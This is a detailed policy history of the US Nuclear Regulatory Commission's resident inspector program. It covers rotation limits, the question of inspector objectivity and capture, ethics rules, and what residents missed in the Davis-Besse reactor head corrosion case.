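GAO did its study between October 1982 and July 1983. Its auditors interviewed 21 residents, four former regional inspectors, and officials of six utilities that ran some of those residents' plants. They also spoke to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which nuclear utilities set up after Three Mile Island to improve safety, and to three citizen groups, including Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists. They got the views of regulators in Canada, France, Germany and Japan through embassies in Washington.

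GAO's auditors wanted to cover all five regions, but they also looked for plants that were easy to reach and inspectors who were available, so the sample was not random. The inspectors also had an interest in the outcome, since GAO was asking about a policy that would make them move.

GAO also tracked the 32 inspectors whom the NRC placed in the program's first year. Nine were still at their original sites, 14 had moved voluntarily to other NRC jobs, three had retired and six had resigned. So 23 of the 32, or 72 percent, had left their sites within about five years without being forced to, which suggests that the NRC could get a good deal of rotation without a rule. But a limit on tenure is meant for inspectors like the other nine, who may have stayed because they had become attached to the plant or the town.

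GAO feared that compulsory moves would lead experienced residents to leave the NRC, as the original transfers to the plants had led regional inspectors to leave. Their replacements would need time to learn both the job and the plant. GAO advised the NRC to set no limit on how long a resident could stay at a plant, encourage residents to move periodically, and keep the power to move any of them when it saw good reason. Managers would consider the resident's performance, objectivity and career goals, any hardship for the family, the utility's record, and the effect of moving many residents at once.

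GAO also described three other ways to protect objectivity, which some regional offices were already using:

- giving each resident a new supervisor every three years, so that someone would take a fresh look at the resident's work
- having supervisors visit the plants every month instead of every quarter
- sending residents to work at other plants for about two weeks at a time.

Most of the 21 residents liked the idea of working at other plants from time to time. One said that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, which is hard to do without seeing other plants. A resident who sees only one plant may come to accept its standards as normal, even without favoring anyone. Another resident suggested having residents travel from their own plants to do some of the regional inspections.

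Monthly visits would have been harder to arrange. Greher and colleagues had reported in 1980 that regional supervisors already had trouble getting to the sites because the resident program had added to their work.

The NRC followed the main recommendation. In January 1984 the commissioners decided not to fix the length of a tour, and to base the length of each assignment on the agency's needs and the resident's performance and continued objectivity. The NRC also revised its policy to specify other ways of assessing objectivity, and GAO recorded both of its recommendations as implemented. As in 1981, the NRC had relaxed the rule at about the time the first residents would have reached the limit. Only 18 months earlier, Palladino had warned Congress that changing the relocation policy could do serious harm.

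### Back to five, then seven, then ten

After four years without a limit, NRC managers returned in 1988 to five years as the desired maximum. They wanted to keep inspectors objective, have someone take "a fresh and vigorous look" at each plant, and build up a pool of experienced people who would take what they had learned to the regional offices and headquarters. The last two reasons would justify moving residents even if all of them stayed impartial. In its 1997 history, the NRC does not mention any resident who lost objectivity during the four years without a limit.

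By 1997 the NRC had also set a desired maximum of five years for its project managers, who handle a plant's affairs from headquarters. They could change plants without moving house, so rotating them cost the agency much less than rotating resident inspectors.

In August 1997 the commissioners approved a plan to suspend the five-year rule for two years, which would save $1.75 million in moving costs. According to a footnote in the budget proposal, the suspension "could serve as a pilot program" to find out whether a longer stay was appropriate. That December the staff said they would phase in a seven-year limit case by case, but they were still working out how to do this and assess the effects. The following April, a subcommittee of the agency's labor-management committee asked for clarification of the pilot, according to a staff paper by the NRC (1998).

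On 21 August 1998, before the pilot could produce a result, the NRC (1998) made seven years the maximum for all new assignments and offered it to current residents, citing "the realities of the budget situation". Eight months earlier, the staff had said they were still deciding how to run the pilot. The commissioners wanted to return to five years if future budgets allowed, so they do not seem to have concluded that seven was better. The seven-year limit lasted 27 years. It applied to each site separately, and the NRC did not restrict anyone's total time as a resident.

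In 2024 the NRC relaxed the limit by allowing senior managers to give a resident more than one tour at the same plant, even back to back, depending on factors such as whether other qualified candidates were available and how many of the plant's senior leaders had changed. But a separate chapter of the NRC's manual still set a flat seven-year maximum, so the two sets of instructions conflicted.

A complaint about one assignment revealed the conflict between the rules. An inspector had finished a tour at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the same licensee, and then become a resident at the licensee's plant next door. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the managers had considered the right factors and that the assignment was allowed, but warned that inconsistent rules could undermine confidence in the NRC and create the appearance of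 a conflict of interest. In response, the NRC removed the flat limit and kept the version with exceptions.

In September 2025 the commissioners raised the general limit to ten years, citing only the "continued difficulty" of filling residents' posts. If about 150 residents all served full tours, the change would cut compulsory moves from about 21 a year to 15. The actual reduction will probably be smaller, because so many residents leave early. The change may help more with recruitment, since a resident's child could complete most of school during a ten-year posting.

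NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) also applies the ten-year maximum to residents at certain factories that make reactor fuel. Promotion to senior resident does not restart the ten years. A tour that ends in winter can continue until summer, but any other extension needs approval from a senior official at headquarters. The NRC should not normally send a resident back to the same factory, even after another job in between. A resident may move to a neighboring facility if it has a different licensee. The assignment in the 2025 complaint would not have met this standard, because the same company ran both plants.

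### Does moving inspectors keep them objective?

The NRC has never had much evidence that limiting inspectors' time at one plant helps keep them objective. In 1997 the staff wrote in one place that the five-year policy "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, and in another that past experience showed that it had. They did not describe that experience or compare residents who had moved with residents who had not.

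Canada is the closest comparison, since it was the only one of the four foreign countries GAO consulted that had resident inspectors. The Canadian regulator said that it had kept two at each nuclear plant for about 20 years, did not make them move, and had not identified even a potential case of lost objectivity. If long stays usually made inspectors less objective, some sign of it would probably have appeared in that time. But GAO was relying on the regulator's own account, and a regulator used to its inspectors' habits might be slow to notice a problem. Because every plant had two inspectors, Canada's experience is also weak evidence about inspectors posted alone.

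The American record has a similar weakness. GAO noted in 1983 that the NRC had not found inspectors' objectivity to be a significant problem, but had only limited ways to test it. Inspectors who don't live near a plant can also be compromised. In one case from the period, the NRC suspended a visiting regional inspector for accepting free tickets from a utility employee.

Violation counts also do not establish whether residents are objective. Greher and colleagues reported that a few NRC employees doubted the residents' objectivity, partly because they felt that residents cited fewer violations than regional inspectors did. A resident could cite fewer violations because of growing too friendly with the licensee or because of getting problems fixed before they became violations.

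Looking at what new residents find when they take over a site would be more informative. If residents become more lenient over time, those who replace someone after six or seven years should find more overlooked problems than those who replace someone after two or three. This comparison would still be imperfect, because a newcomer might find more problems just by seeing the plant with fresh eyes, or fewer because they don't know it yet. But residents leave often enough that the NRC has had plenty of cases to compare.

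Some limit still makes sense, because a loss of objectivity is hard to detect and a rule that applies to everyone spares managers from accusing an individual inspector of it. The case for any particular length is much weaker. Since 1981 the NRC has set the limit largely according to what it could afford and whom it could hire.

With tours extended to ten years, the NRC also relies more on catching a loss of objectivity after it happens. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that the staff considered the agency's other safeguards sufficient to detect any loss caused by longer tours. The commissioners have ordered a later review of the change, but the NRC defined the review's subject as recruitment and retention, not objectivity.

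## Does daily contact with the licensee weaken an inspector's judgment?

The NRC makes resident inspectors move because it fears that working beside a plant's staff every day will weaken their judgment. Greher and colleagues called this fear the major obstacle to starting the program. More than half of the headquarters officials whom the contractor Teknekron interviewed for their report had not favored resident inspection at the time of the trial. These officials generally came to accept that it would give inspectors more time at the plants.

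### How a resident might drift

A new resident leaves a regional office full of people who do the same job, and may move to a small town where the utility is the main employer. Most of the resident's contact with the NRC is then by telephone. In 1979 GAO expected that the resident would soon know many, perhaps most, of the plant's employees by first name and would come to feel part of the plant's organization. The resident might even start defending the plant against outsiders, because criticism of the plant also reflects on its inspector.

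That last possibility is the most worrying because it doesn't depend on friendship. Even a resident who disliked everyone at the plant would be embarrassed to discover that the maintenance program they had been approving for five years was bad.

Some of the NRC employees who spoke to Teknekron thought residents would probably lose objectivity whatever the agency did, because they would be cut off from colleagues who shared the NRC's firm approach and surrounded by people who were "hostile, anti-NRC, pro-nuclear". Others saw no danger. They argued that residents had no more incentive than regional inspectors to go easy on a licensee, and that so many inspectors visited each plant that one person's bias could do little harm. The argument about the number of inspectors was reasonable in 1980 but is weaker now that the NRC is cutting back visits by specialists.

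Volgenau's staff also worried that residents would become involved in the licensee's decisions, a separate risk from sympathy for the plant's staff. If a manager asks whether the NRC would accept a certain repair and the resident says yes, the resident then has a stake in the repair's success and may later have to inspect it. Licensees told Teknekron that they asked residents what the rules meant, and might ask how other utilities had solved a problem, but did not ask them to choose the solution.

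A resident inspector who hopes to work for the licensee has a reason to please it, even if the inspector has no friends at the plant and has never given it advice. Moving the inspector to another plant ends the daily friendships and brings in someone who did not give the earlier advice. It does much less to remove the incentive of a future job, because the licensee or any other utility can still hire the inspector after the move.

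### What familiarity is good for

Daily contact might make residents lenient, but it also helps them get information. Licensee employees told Teknekron that when an inspector was personable and concentrated on important safety issues, they felt inclined to offer more than a question required. Residents also knew who could best answer a question and could go straight to that person, without an escort and without waiting for a manager to find the right document.

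Problems also got fixed faster. Licensees liked settling what they called "nickel-and-dime" issues face to face instead of by phone with a regional office. After citing a violation, a resident could check every day whether the licensee was correcting it.

Some residents said that plant staff found them useful in persuading management to update old equipment or give up poor practices. Operators and mechanics may want things that their managers don't want to pay for, so a resident who sympathizes with them could be harder on the company. This complicates the usual picture of an inspector who grows too close to the plant.

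Most of the licensee employees felt that having a resident was about as rewarding as having a policeman in the living room, although those with more experience of a resident seemed less concerned about disruption. NRC staff thought that residents needed unusual personal skills to be firm without antagonizing the licensee or betraying confidences. Trust can make an inspector's job harder, because a resident who depends on people's willingness to talk has some reason not to make trouble over what they reveal.

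### What the NRC means by objectivity

The NRC defined objectivity in manual chapter 0215, which it wrote because regional managers had been judging residents' objectivity without formal guidelines. The June 1986 version defines an objective inspector as one who is free from both partiality and antagonism toward a licensee, a vendor or their employees, "as evidenced by patterns of the inspector's actions". Supervisors were therefore to judge inspectors on their habits, not on a single incident.

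The chapter describes good and bad patterns for different parts of the job:

| Part of the job | Good pattern | Bad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Checking information | Independently tries to verify what the licensee says | Relies on the licensee's unsupported word and does not follow up |
| Language | Discusses the licensee and the NRC in moderate terms | Uses biased language, or reacts to NRC policy by protecting the licensee |
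| Responding to incidents | Is willing to follow up significant events, including outside working hours | Fails to do so |

In 1980, supervisors listened for residents who said "my licensee". The 1986 chapter dismisses such pronouns as trivial and tells supervisors to listen instead for repeated strong language, whether hostile or defensive.

A resident's immediate supervisor judged these patterns continuously and wrote up the result once a year. The supervisor was supposed to allow for the inspector's experience, expertise and time at the site, and to consult others who had worked with the inspector. If a resident seemed to be losing objectivity, the supervisor would raise this with the resident and, if necessary, take further steps, such as assigning a different supervisor.

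### Could a supervisor notice?

A supervisor could probably spot a resident who never checked anything or who argued the licensee's case in meetings, but gradual leniency would be much harder to see. A resident who was becoming lenient would be more likely to start deciding that borderline problems were minor. The NRC keeps no count of minor problems and requires managers to make sure that inspectors do not track or chart them. The supervisor may therefore have no record of the decisions in which a change would first appear, although an outside team could reconstruct some of them from the licensee's problem log.

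Under the 1986 chapter, supervisors also looked for unexplained changes in the number or severity of violations an inspector cited when the licensee's performance seemed unchanged. But supervisors learned about that performance largely from the resident. The check would also miss an inspector who had been lenient from the start.

Another of the chapter's tests was even weaker. The NRC periodically brought together staff who knew a plant to rate the licensee's performance. If nobody at these reviews expressed concern about an inspector's objectivity, the NRC counted their silence as evidence that the inspector was still objective. But staff might also have said nothing because they had no way of knowing whether the inspector was objective, or because they were unwilling to accuse a colleague.

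NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* took effect in March 2025, and the NRC (2026) still listed it as current in August. It keeps almost the same definition but replaces the old patterns with nine questions for managers. These include whether the facts support the inspector's findings, whether the inspector independently verifies information, and how the licensee's people respond to the inspector's questions. The last question is a good one because a manager might see plant staff treat the resident as one of their own or ignore the resident altogether.

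A manager has to be on site to see this. In 1986, supervisors had to visit each site at least once a quarter. Under the current rules, they should visit one of their sites each quarter and must watch each of their inspectors at work at least once a year if practicable. A supervisor with three sites had to make at least 12 visits a year under the old rule but could now make as few as four. Supervisors still talk to their residents several times a week and write an annual assessment of each inspector's objectivity, but they may now be basing more of that assessment on what the resident tells them.

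### The safeguards

Volgenau's staff did not rely on supervisors alone. In 1977 they proposed to protect residents' objectivity by:

- making the job satisfying enough, professionally and financially, to reduce the temptation
- choosing people of high caliber
- investigating candidates' backgrounds
- stating the standards of conduct clearly
- explaining residents' duties and the limits of their authority
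- reviewing their work closely, including at the plant
- sending regional inspectors and special teams to inspect the same sites
- transferring residents periodically, or early if they had lost their objectivity.

The first five would make a loss of objectivity less likely but would not reveal one, while the reviews and additional inspections might. By 1980, however, the special teams had not tried to assess any inspector's objectivity directly.

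This list did not include a second resident because the staff were planning for one at most sites. Other federal agencies with resident inspectors consistently recommended having a second resident, and Greher and colleagues thought it might be the best protection of all. They admitted that the junior resident would not be a true equal, especially since many were new to the NRC. A newcomer is poorly placed to tell an experienced senior resident that they have become too easy on the plant. Two residents who share an office for years could also both become too lenient.

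The NRC did not assign residents to plants run by a utility that had recently employed them. By 1986 it also required residents to spend at least a week a year inspecting at another site, and it still does. The NRC applies the same rule to residents at fuel factories and calls the trip an objectivity visit. A week lets residents see how another plant does things, but it is too short to offset daily contact with their own licensee during the rest of the year.

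### What the rules cost families

The early conduct rules banned much more than bribery. According to an old manual chapter, inspectors could not go out to eat or to a place of entertainment with a licensee's employees, even if the inspectors paid their own way. They could not accept a meal, although the NRC made an exception for a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection. Greher and colleagues reported that residents could not carpool to work with plant employees, ride the company bus or join in social events sponsored by the licensee.

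These restrictions extended to residents' families. GAO described a resident having to watch which clubs his wife joined and who his children's best friends were. Plant employees might be the only people in town with a background and interests similar to the resident's. The local press, officials or opponents of the plant also attacked some residents' integrity, and their families heard these attacks.

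GAO thought the NRC needed a strict code but expected it to hurt recruitment. The auditors also suspected that a family's social difficulties would make it even harder for an inspector to stay objective. This seems plausible, since Greher and colleagues named isolation from the NRC and frequent contact with the licensee as the two main causes of lost objectivity. A resident with no friends outside work may value the company of people at the plant more.

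In 1994 the NRC dropped many of its own restrictions and adopted the government-wide federal ethics rules. Under NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025), residents may take part in local sports, religious activities and youth groups where they might have minor dealings with plant employees. They may pay to eat in the plant cafeteria, join a coffee club there, and use a credit union associated with the licensee. They may buy a house from a plant employee at a fair price on the open market, but not from the licensee. A spouse or child may work in the industry if managers arrange the inspector's duties to minimize conflicts of interest.

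Some of the old prohibitions remain. Residents should not attend the licensee's parties except in an official capacity, and should not normally accept rides to work from it. They must consult their managers about friendships with its employees. In 2022, the NRC described the program in stricter terms, writing that it discouraged residents from social activities involving plant employees and required them to disclose existing relationships.

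Under the current rules, a resident may also inspect a neighbor's routine work, but should seek guidance if the inspection involves an allegation or a critical evaluation. The resident has to recognize the difference. A routine check becomes critical only when the inspector finds something wrong, so an inspector who would rather not find a problem may never seek guidance.

Relaxing the rules was probably right. The old rules made life harder for resident inspectors and their families, and could not stop the inspectors from getting to know people they saw at work all day.

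### What evidence is there?

The 1974 trial produced no detectable loss of objectivity, but it had only two inspectors. In March 1980 Greher and colleagues reported no clear evidence that any resident had lost objectivity. They drew on a full year of experience at 12 sites and a total of somewhat more than 23.5 person-years through September 1979. Much of the evidence came from supervisors who talked to their residents almost every workday, usually by telephone.

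The few NRC employees who disagreed did so partly because they thought residents cited fewer violations. Suppose a resident notices ten problems, gets the licensee to fix six before they break any rule, and cites the other four as violations. A regional inspector who notices only five problems, after all five have become violations, cites five. The resident has found twice as many problems but looks more lenient. However, a resident who ignored six of the ten problems would also cite four.

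GAO's 1983 report describes a proven lapse by the regional inspector (not a resident) who accepted free tickets. The NRC suspended the inspector for 30 days without pay and barred them from inspecting that utility's plant again. Accepting tickets is much easier to prove than going easy on a friend, so the cases that come to light may not be typical.

A later case did involve a resident. In December 2021 Gregory Croon, a former senior resident at the North Anna plant in Virginia, pleaded guilty to making false statements in inspection reports. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Former U.S. NRC Senior Resident Inspector Found Guilty of Making False Statements*, a copy of the Inspector General's announcement. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021) reports that Croon had retired in 2020 and that the Inspector General and the Department of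 Justice investigated him jointly.

The guilty plea alone is not evidence of sympathy for the licensee, since an inspector might also falsify a report to avoid work. It is more troubling for the NRC's method of supervision, because inspection reports are one of the main things managers use to judge an inspector's objectivity, and fabricated reports are of little use for that.

The Inspector General has also criticized the quality of inspection at particular plants. RadWaste Monitor's *Inspection procedures at Diablo Canyon still pass muster after feedwater leak investigation* (2022) reports that the NRC disputed a suggestion that it had been lax at Diablo Canyon in California. A poor inspection doesn't necessarily show that daily contact weakened the inspector's judgment, because the inspector may have been busy, badly trained or looking somewhere else.

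Staff surveys do not help much. The results Lochbaum published from the Inspector General's 2014 survey of residents were mostly about the support they received. In that survey, 78 percent felt the inspection requirements gave them enough flexibility to do the job, but the published results did not cover whether residents felt pressure to be lenient. A resident who had slowly adopted the plant's point of view might not feel any pressure anyway.

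The evidence therefore suggests that the NRC has rarely proved serious misconduct by residents. It does not show whether residents become slightly more lenient each year, which is closer to what Congress feared in 1978.

### Moving to the industry

The NRC has always hired people from the nuclear industry, and some of its inspectors go back to it. According to GAO, six of the first 32 residents had resigned by 1983 and three had retired. At most 19 percent had therefore left for jobs with licensees, unless some of the retirees also took such jobs. Of the 109 residents who left the program from fiscal year 1994 through 1997, 72 took other jobs at the NRC. That leaves at most 37, or 34 percent, who went to the industry, and some of those may have retired or gone to work in another field.

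These figures suggest that most residents who left did not go to work in the industry. They don't show how many had hoped to, and that hope could affect an inspector's judgment even if no job followed. It could make an inspector more thorough or more lenient, because a utility might want to hire someone who is good at finding problems before the NRC does, but it might also avoid someone who has caused it a lot of trouble.

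Federal ethics rules address the more obvious conflicts. According to NRC's *Job Seeking*, an employee who is negotiating for a job may not, without a waiver, work on any matter that would directly affect the prospective employer's finances. For example, someone who has applied to work for a licensee may not work on its license amendment. Nearly all of a resident's work concerns one licensee, so this restriction would be awkward, and a resident who wanted a job at the plant would have good reason to delay applying. The rule does not cover a resident who hopes to work there but has not yet applied or begun negotiating.

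Other restrictions apply after an employee leaves the NRC. NRC's *Post-Employment Restrictions* describes a permanent ban on representing anyone else before the government in a specific matter, such as an inspection, in which the former employee was personally and substantially involved. NRC's *Summary of Major Post-Employment Restrictions* also lists a two-year ban for former supervisors and a one-year ban for former senior officials. These rules restrict lobbying but not employment, and NRC guidance from 2021 says former senior officials may do business at a nuclear utility and even meet NRC staff there, as long as they don't try to influence the staff on agency business.

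### Inspectors or their managers?

Critics of the NRC have often worried less about residents than about the people above them. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, from about 1996, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) accused the agency of yielding to the industry for nearly twenty years. In the foreword, a lawyer at Public Citizen, another advocacy group, called this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. The title quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure when it did not have to.

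POGO based most of its case on decisions that residents do not make. Since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues affecting many reactors without requiring any changes. It had not verified 389 important safety improvements that licensees reported making.

The NRC answered that it considered an issue resolved if it had either set new requirements or documented a decision that none were needed. This is partly fair, since a study may show that a feared problem is not very dangerous. The NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, also said that the industry was responsible for safety and that the NRC was essentially an auditing agency. In 1995 the NRC introduced a new system for tracking safety issues.

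The NRC should have worried more about at least one of the closed issues, the risk that debris could block emergency cooling water to a reactor. The agency closed that issue in 1985 without requiring changes at operating plants. Strainers then clogged at the Perry plant in Ohio twice in 1993 and at Limerick in Pennsylvania in 1995, and new tests suggested that the danger was greater than the NRC had thought.

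POGO's most relevant evidence about inspectors comes from a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General. Inspectors said the agency had discouraged them from finding violations, and that those who found them were passed over for rewards and promotions. This is the reverse of what Congress had feared, since the inspectors wanted to be strict and the pressure to be lenient came from inside the NRC. POGO does not say how many inspectors made the complaint, so it is hard to know how widespread the problem was.

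The Union of Concerned Scientists has also criticized the NRC's support for residents more than the residents themselves. Lochbaum called residents the agency's first line of defense and wanted the rest of the NRC to give them better technical help.

Licensees have a regular way to complain about inspectors. According to an NRC change notice (2025), it dates to December 1991, when the agency's staff was ordered to collect feedback from licensees and report on it every year. Senior NRC managers who visit a plant now ask its managers how the agency's program is working there. Supervisors are also supposed to ask whether there have been significant conflicts over findings. If a licensee complains, the NRC has to check whether the complaint is valid and, if so, correct the problem.

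Feedback from licensees helps the NRC find inspectors who are hostile or arbitrary, as its definition of objectivity requires. But licensees have good reason to complain about a strict inspector and none to report a lenient one. Even if managers handle each complaint fairly, inspectors may learn that they can avoid questions from their managers by being lenient.

The 1986 manual chapter could have added to this pressure. Its signs of objectivity included generally agreeing with regional managers about how serious an event was, supporting their final decisions, and consistently representing the NRC's view on whether a plant could restart. An inspector who was right about a danger that managers preferred to play down would have seemed less objective under these tests, although there is good reason to want inspectors to apply the agency's standards instead of their own.

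Recent cases also involve managers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's report for April to September 2025 lists an investigation into a supervisor's alleged suppression of violations at a nuclear plant. The office's report for the previous six months covers a case in which senior managers failed to give advance notice of meetings with people outside the agency, and another in which employees owned securities that the NRC forbids.

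The hope of a job can also affect senior officials. POGO's *IG Found Former NRC Commissioner Merrifield Violated Ethics Laws* describes an investigation of Jeffrey Merrifield, who contacted potential employers while still voting as a commissioner. The Inspector General determined that Merrifield took part in 27 final decisions that could have benefited licensees or their contractors. In a letter to a later NRC chairman, POGO wrote that in 2007 Merrifield asked a licensee's chief executive why he had not received a job offer. Merrifield was still at the NRC when he later signed a contract with the Shaw Group, which owned 20 percent of the reactor maker Westinghouse. The Department of Justice declined to prosecute.

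A lenient resident can do harm at one plant, where a colleague or a visiting specialist may notice what the resident missed, but a lenient manager can weaken inspection at several plants and a lenient commissioner at all of them. Managers also decide what happens to a resident's more serious findings, so even an objective resident cannot make up for a manager who does not want to act.

The evidence suggests that pressure from inside the NRC is a bigger problem than friendship with plant staff, though it is thin for both. Inspectors who are told to drop a violation can report it to the Inspector General, but those who have gradually come to see things the plant's way probably don't know it and so have nothing to report.

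## What have resident inspectors found, and what have they missed?

Nobody knows how much safer resident inspectors have made American reactors. GAO reported in 1979 that the NRC had no definitive way to measure whether inspection worked, and the NRC does not seem to have found one since.

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether resident inspectors help prevent them. Suppose a group of 100 reactors would average one accident every ten years without residents, and that residents cut this rate in half. Over 20 years, the chance of the group having no more than one accident would be 74 percent with residents and 41 percent without them. A regulator who saw one accident in that time could not tell whether the inspectors had helped.

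A fall in the number of violations could mean either better plants or more lenient inspectors. Both may have happened in the 1990s. Plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, but The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the NRC's fines and citations also dropped sharply after Congress threatened the agency's budget. It cites a study by three political scientists who concluded that the NRC had become much softer.

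### The comparison the NRC could have made

A better test would compare plants that had residents with plants that did not, and for a short time there were both. Greher and colleagues reported that, of the sites with reactors running or preparing to start, 31 had residents in November 1979 and 33 did not. The NRC could have followed both groups for a year or two and compared their equipment failures and operating errors.

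The comparison would have been far from perfect, because the NRC had not chosen the early sites at random and every plant was changing its practices after Three Mile Island. The NRC could have partly corrected for these problems by comparing the change in each plant's record when its resident arrived with the change over the same period at plants still waiting for one.

The NRC commissioned its contractor Teknekron to evaluate the program's first full year by July 1980 and its second by March 1981. It is unclear what Teknekron concluded, or whether it compared sites that had residents with sites that didn't. By the end of 1982, almost no sites without residents were left for such a comparison.

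The NRC later reduced the number of residents at sites with several reactors, and found that this was one of several reasons its regions struggled to finish their required inspections in 2002. This shows that residents help get inspections done, but not how much those inspections improve safety. The pandemic came closer to an experiment because it kept inspectors away from the plants, but the number of problems they found had already been falling for years, which makes the effect of their absence hard to isolate.

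### What inspectors and utilities thought

Evaluators have lacked a good measure of results, so they have mostly asked people for their opinions. GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985) surveyed NRC inspection staff and utility officials. Most respondents believed that utilities complied with the regulations and that the inspection program ensured safe operation. Many thought the program had improved since Three Mile Island.

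Most also wanted the NRC to put more resources into inspection, and about 40 percent of the inspectors said they did not have enough time to check that plants complied with the rules. GAO found some support for this complaint, since the average time spent inspecting each plant fell in 1983 even though the NRC was adding requirements. Oddly, most people thought the program ensured safety even though so many inspectors said they lacked the time to check compliance. They may have trusted the utilities to run their plants safely whether or not an inspector was looking, in which case their confidence is weak evidence of the value of inspection.

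GAO was more critical of how the NRC managed the program. The NRC was not using utilities' reports of breakdowns and errors to decide what to inspect, and some of its procedures were too vague. Inspectors sometimes missed required training because they were too busy. The NRC responded by identifying 64 procedures that needed work. It dropped or replaced 15, substantially revised 12, began rewriting 27, and scheduled the other 10 for 1986.

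GAO recorded the NRC as having carried out nine of its 11 recommendations, but the NRC had carried out some of those nine only in part. For example, GAO had asked the agency to analyze which inspections it was doing at each plant and how often they found violations. In October 1985 the NRC began compiling quarterly figures on the inspections but left out the violations.

The NRC rejected two GAO recommendations about the utilities' own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In another retreat from the special teams that Volgenau had proposed, the NRC had cut back its team inspections because the institute was doing similar evaluations. GAO wanted the agency to keep a list of the institute's reports and to do more team inspections if it had trouble getting the reports. The NRC replied that its inspectors could read them at the plants and that it had other ways to monitor the institute's work.

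### A leak under the insulation

Inspectors have found problems that plants missed. An NRC employee told Nilsen that some were "significant safety findings", but did not describe any. NRC's 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* gives a specific example from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

In December 1998, workers there looking for leaks of reactor cooling water found one at a valve. The water contained boric acid, which can corrode steel, and a leak at another valve had recently damaged three of the eight nuts holding that valve together. The workers still planned to repair the new leak without removing the insulation to check for corrosion. After the resident questioned this, they changed the plan and found a second leak under the insulation, running about three quarters of the way around the joint between the valve's body and its cover.

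This is what a resident inspector is for. Someone who visited a week later might have read that the plant had found and repaired a leaking valve, and seen nothing wrong.

The NRC's inspection report praised the plant for its efforts to minimize the leak, but the summary did not mention that the original plan was inadequate or that the NRC had prompted the change. Managers used these summaries to judge the plant's performance, so the resident's discovery of the problem made the licensee look better.

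The example also suggests why so few catches are well documented. If a resident asks a good question and the plant fixes the problem, there may be nothing to investigate and little to write down. The public record therefore probably understates what residents prevent, though nobody can say by how much. Failures get much longer reports, and the longest is about the same plant.

### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

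The reactor at Davis-Besse sits inside a steel vessel with a removable lid, called the head. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head and let control rods move in and out of the reactor. If a nozzle cracks, cooling water, which contains boric acid, can seep onto the head. The water usually boils off and leaves dry acid crystals that do little harm, but acid that stays wet can eat through the steel.

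On 5 March 2002, a cracked nozzle tipped to one side after workers had machined it during a repair. More than six inches of steel normally held the nozzle in place, but acid had dissolved the steel next to it and left a hole the size of a pineapple. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the job, was holding in the water at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. GAO reported in 2004 that, by the NRC's preliminary estimate, the plant could have run for another two to 13 months before the reactor vessel head failed.

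The hole was found by the licensee, FirstEnergy, not by an NRC inspector. FirstEnergy was checking the nozzles for cracks because NRC headquarters had asked similar plants to do so after dangerous cracks were discovered in 2001 at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

The NRC's investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. There had been plenty of signs:

| Sign | Before mid-1998 | Afterwards |
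|---|---|---|
| Cooling water leaking from unknown sources | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning boric acid off the building's air coolers | Seldom necessary | 28 times from late 1998 to May 2001 |
| Replacing filters on the radiation monitors | Monthly | Sometimes daily |

Starting in May 1999, the filters also collected fine rust particles. A laboratory concluded that the rust probably came from a very small steam leak.

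The leak would have been hard to measure. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one fortieth of what the NRC allowed from unknown sources. That was also only a small part of the increase in leakage since 1998, so an inspector who tried to trace the extra water might have found other leaks first. The rust was a better clue because it meant something made of steel was corroding.

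### What the residents knew

According to GAO, the residents knew about all the signs of leakage. They discussed the leakage or related problems in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999. In the last report, they wrote that the source of the rust was still unknown and that FirstEnergy planned a thorough search during its refueling shutdown in spring 2000. The NRC did not check whether the search took place. The NRC task force found that FirstEnergy had apparently done only its routine inspections.

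The NRC did not question FirstEnergy's two weak explanations for the acid closely enough. FirstEnergy blamed relief valves, but these released steam, which carries much less boric acid than the water does. It also blamed the joints where the control rod equipment was bolted on above the head, but it had inspected these in 1999 and found no leaks.

The best chance to discover the damage came in April 2000, when FirstEnergy shut the reactor down and workers found red-brown deposits on the head. They estimated the volume at 15 gallons and attached photographs to their report.

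A FirstEnergy official said he had shown this report to one of the two residents. That resident told GAO he did not remember it but had no reason to doubt the official. He said he would not have thought the photographs significant, because he did not know what the rust and acid might mean. The other resident said he had quite possibly read the report but would have assumed the plant would clean the head before restarting.

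The former senior resident told the task force that he had known about the boric acid. He remembered white crystals but did not think they mattered, so he did not investigate or tell his supervisor. The year before, after the damage to the valve, he had reviewed the plant's program for controlling boric acid corrosion and judged it favorably. Nothing suggests that he was protecting FirstEnergy, but his earlier approval of the program gave him a reason not to check it again.

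FirstEnergy did not finish cleaning the head, although its records indicated that it had. The plant's quality assurance staff praised the cleaning without watching it or seeing the head. Someone had also raised a concern about how much of the head was clean, but the plant's employee concerns program apparently never processed it. A resident who asked to see the head before the restart could have discovered all of this.

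### Too few inspectors?

From November 1998 to October 1999, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two, because the senior resident had moved to another site and the NRC was slow to find a replacement. The remaining resident also had to carry out a special inspection of the damaged valve by himself. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the same region.

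The regional office was stretched too. Three of its other plants were in long shutdowns because of safety problems, and it considered Davis-Besse a good performer. For much of the time it had no senior engineer assigned to the plant. No senior manager visited in 1998, and the managers in charge of the residents' division did not visit between July 1999 and February 2002.

The shortage probably explains why nobody pursued the rust in 1999, but not what happened in April 2000, when both residents' posts were filled. NRC (2000) lists four inspectors for the period that included the shutdown: the two residents, the senior resident from the Perry plant and an engineer. A specialist also inspected a weld on the head the week FirstEnergy filmed the deposits, and later remembered nothing unusual.

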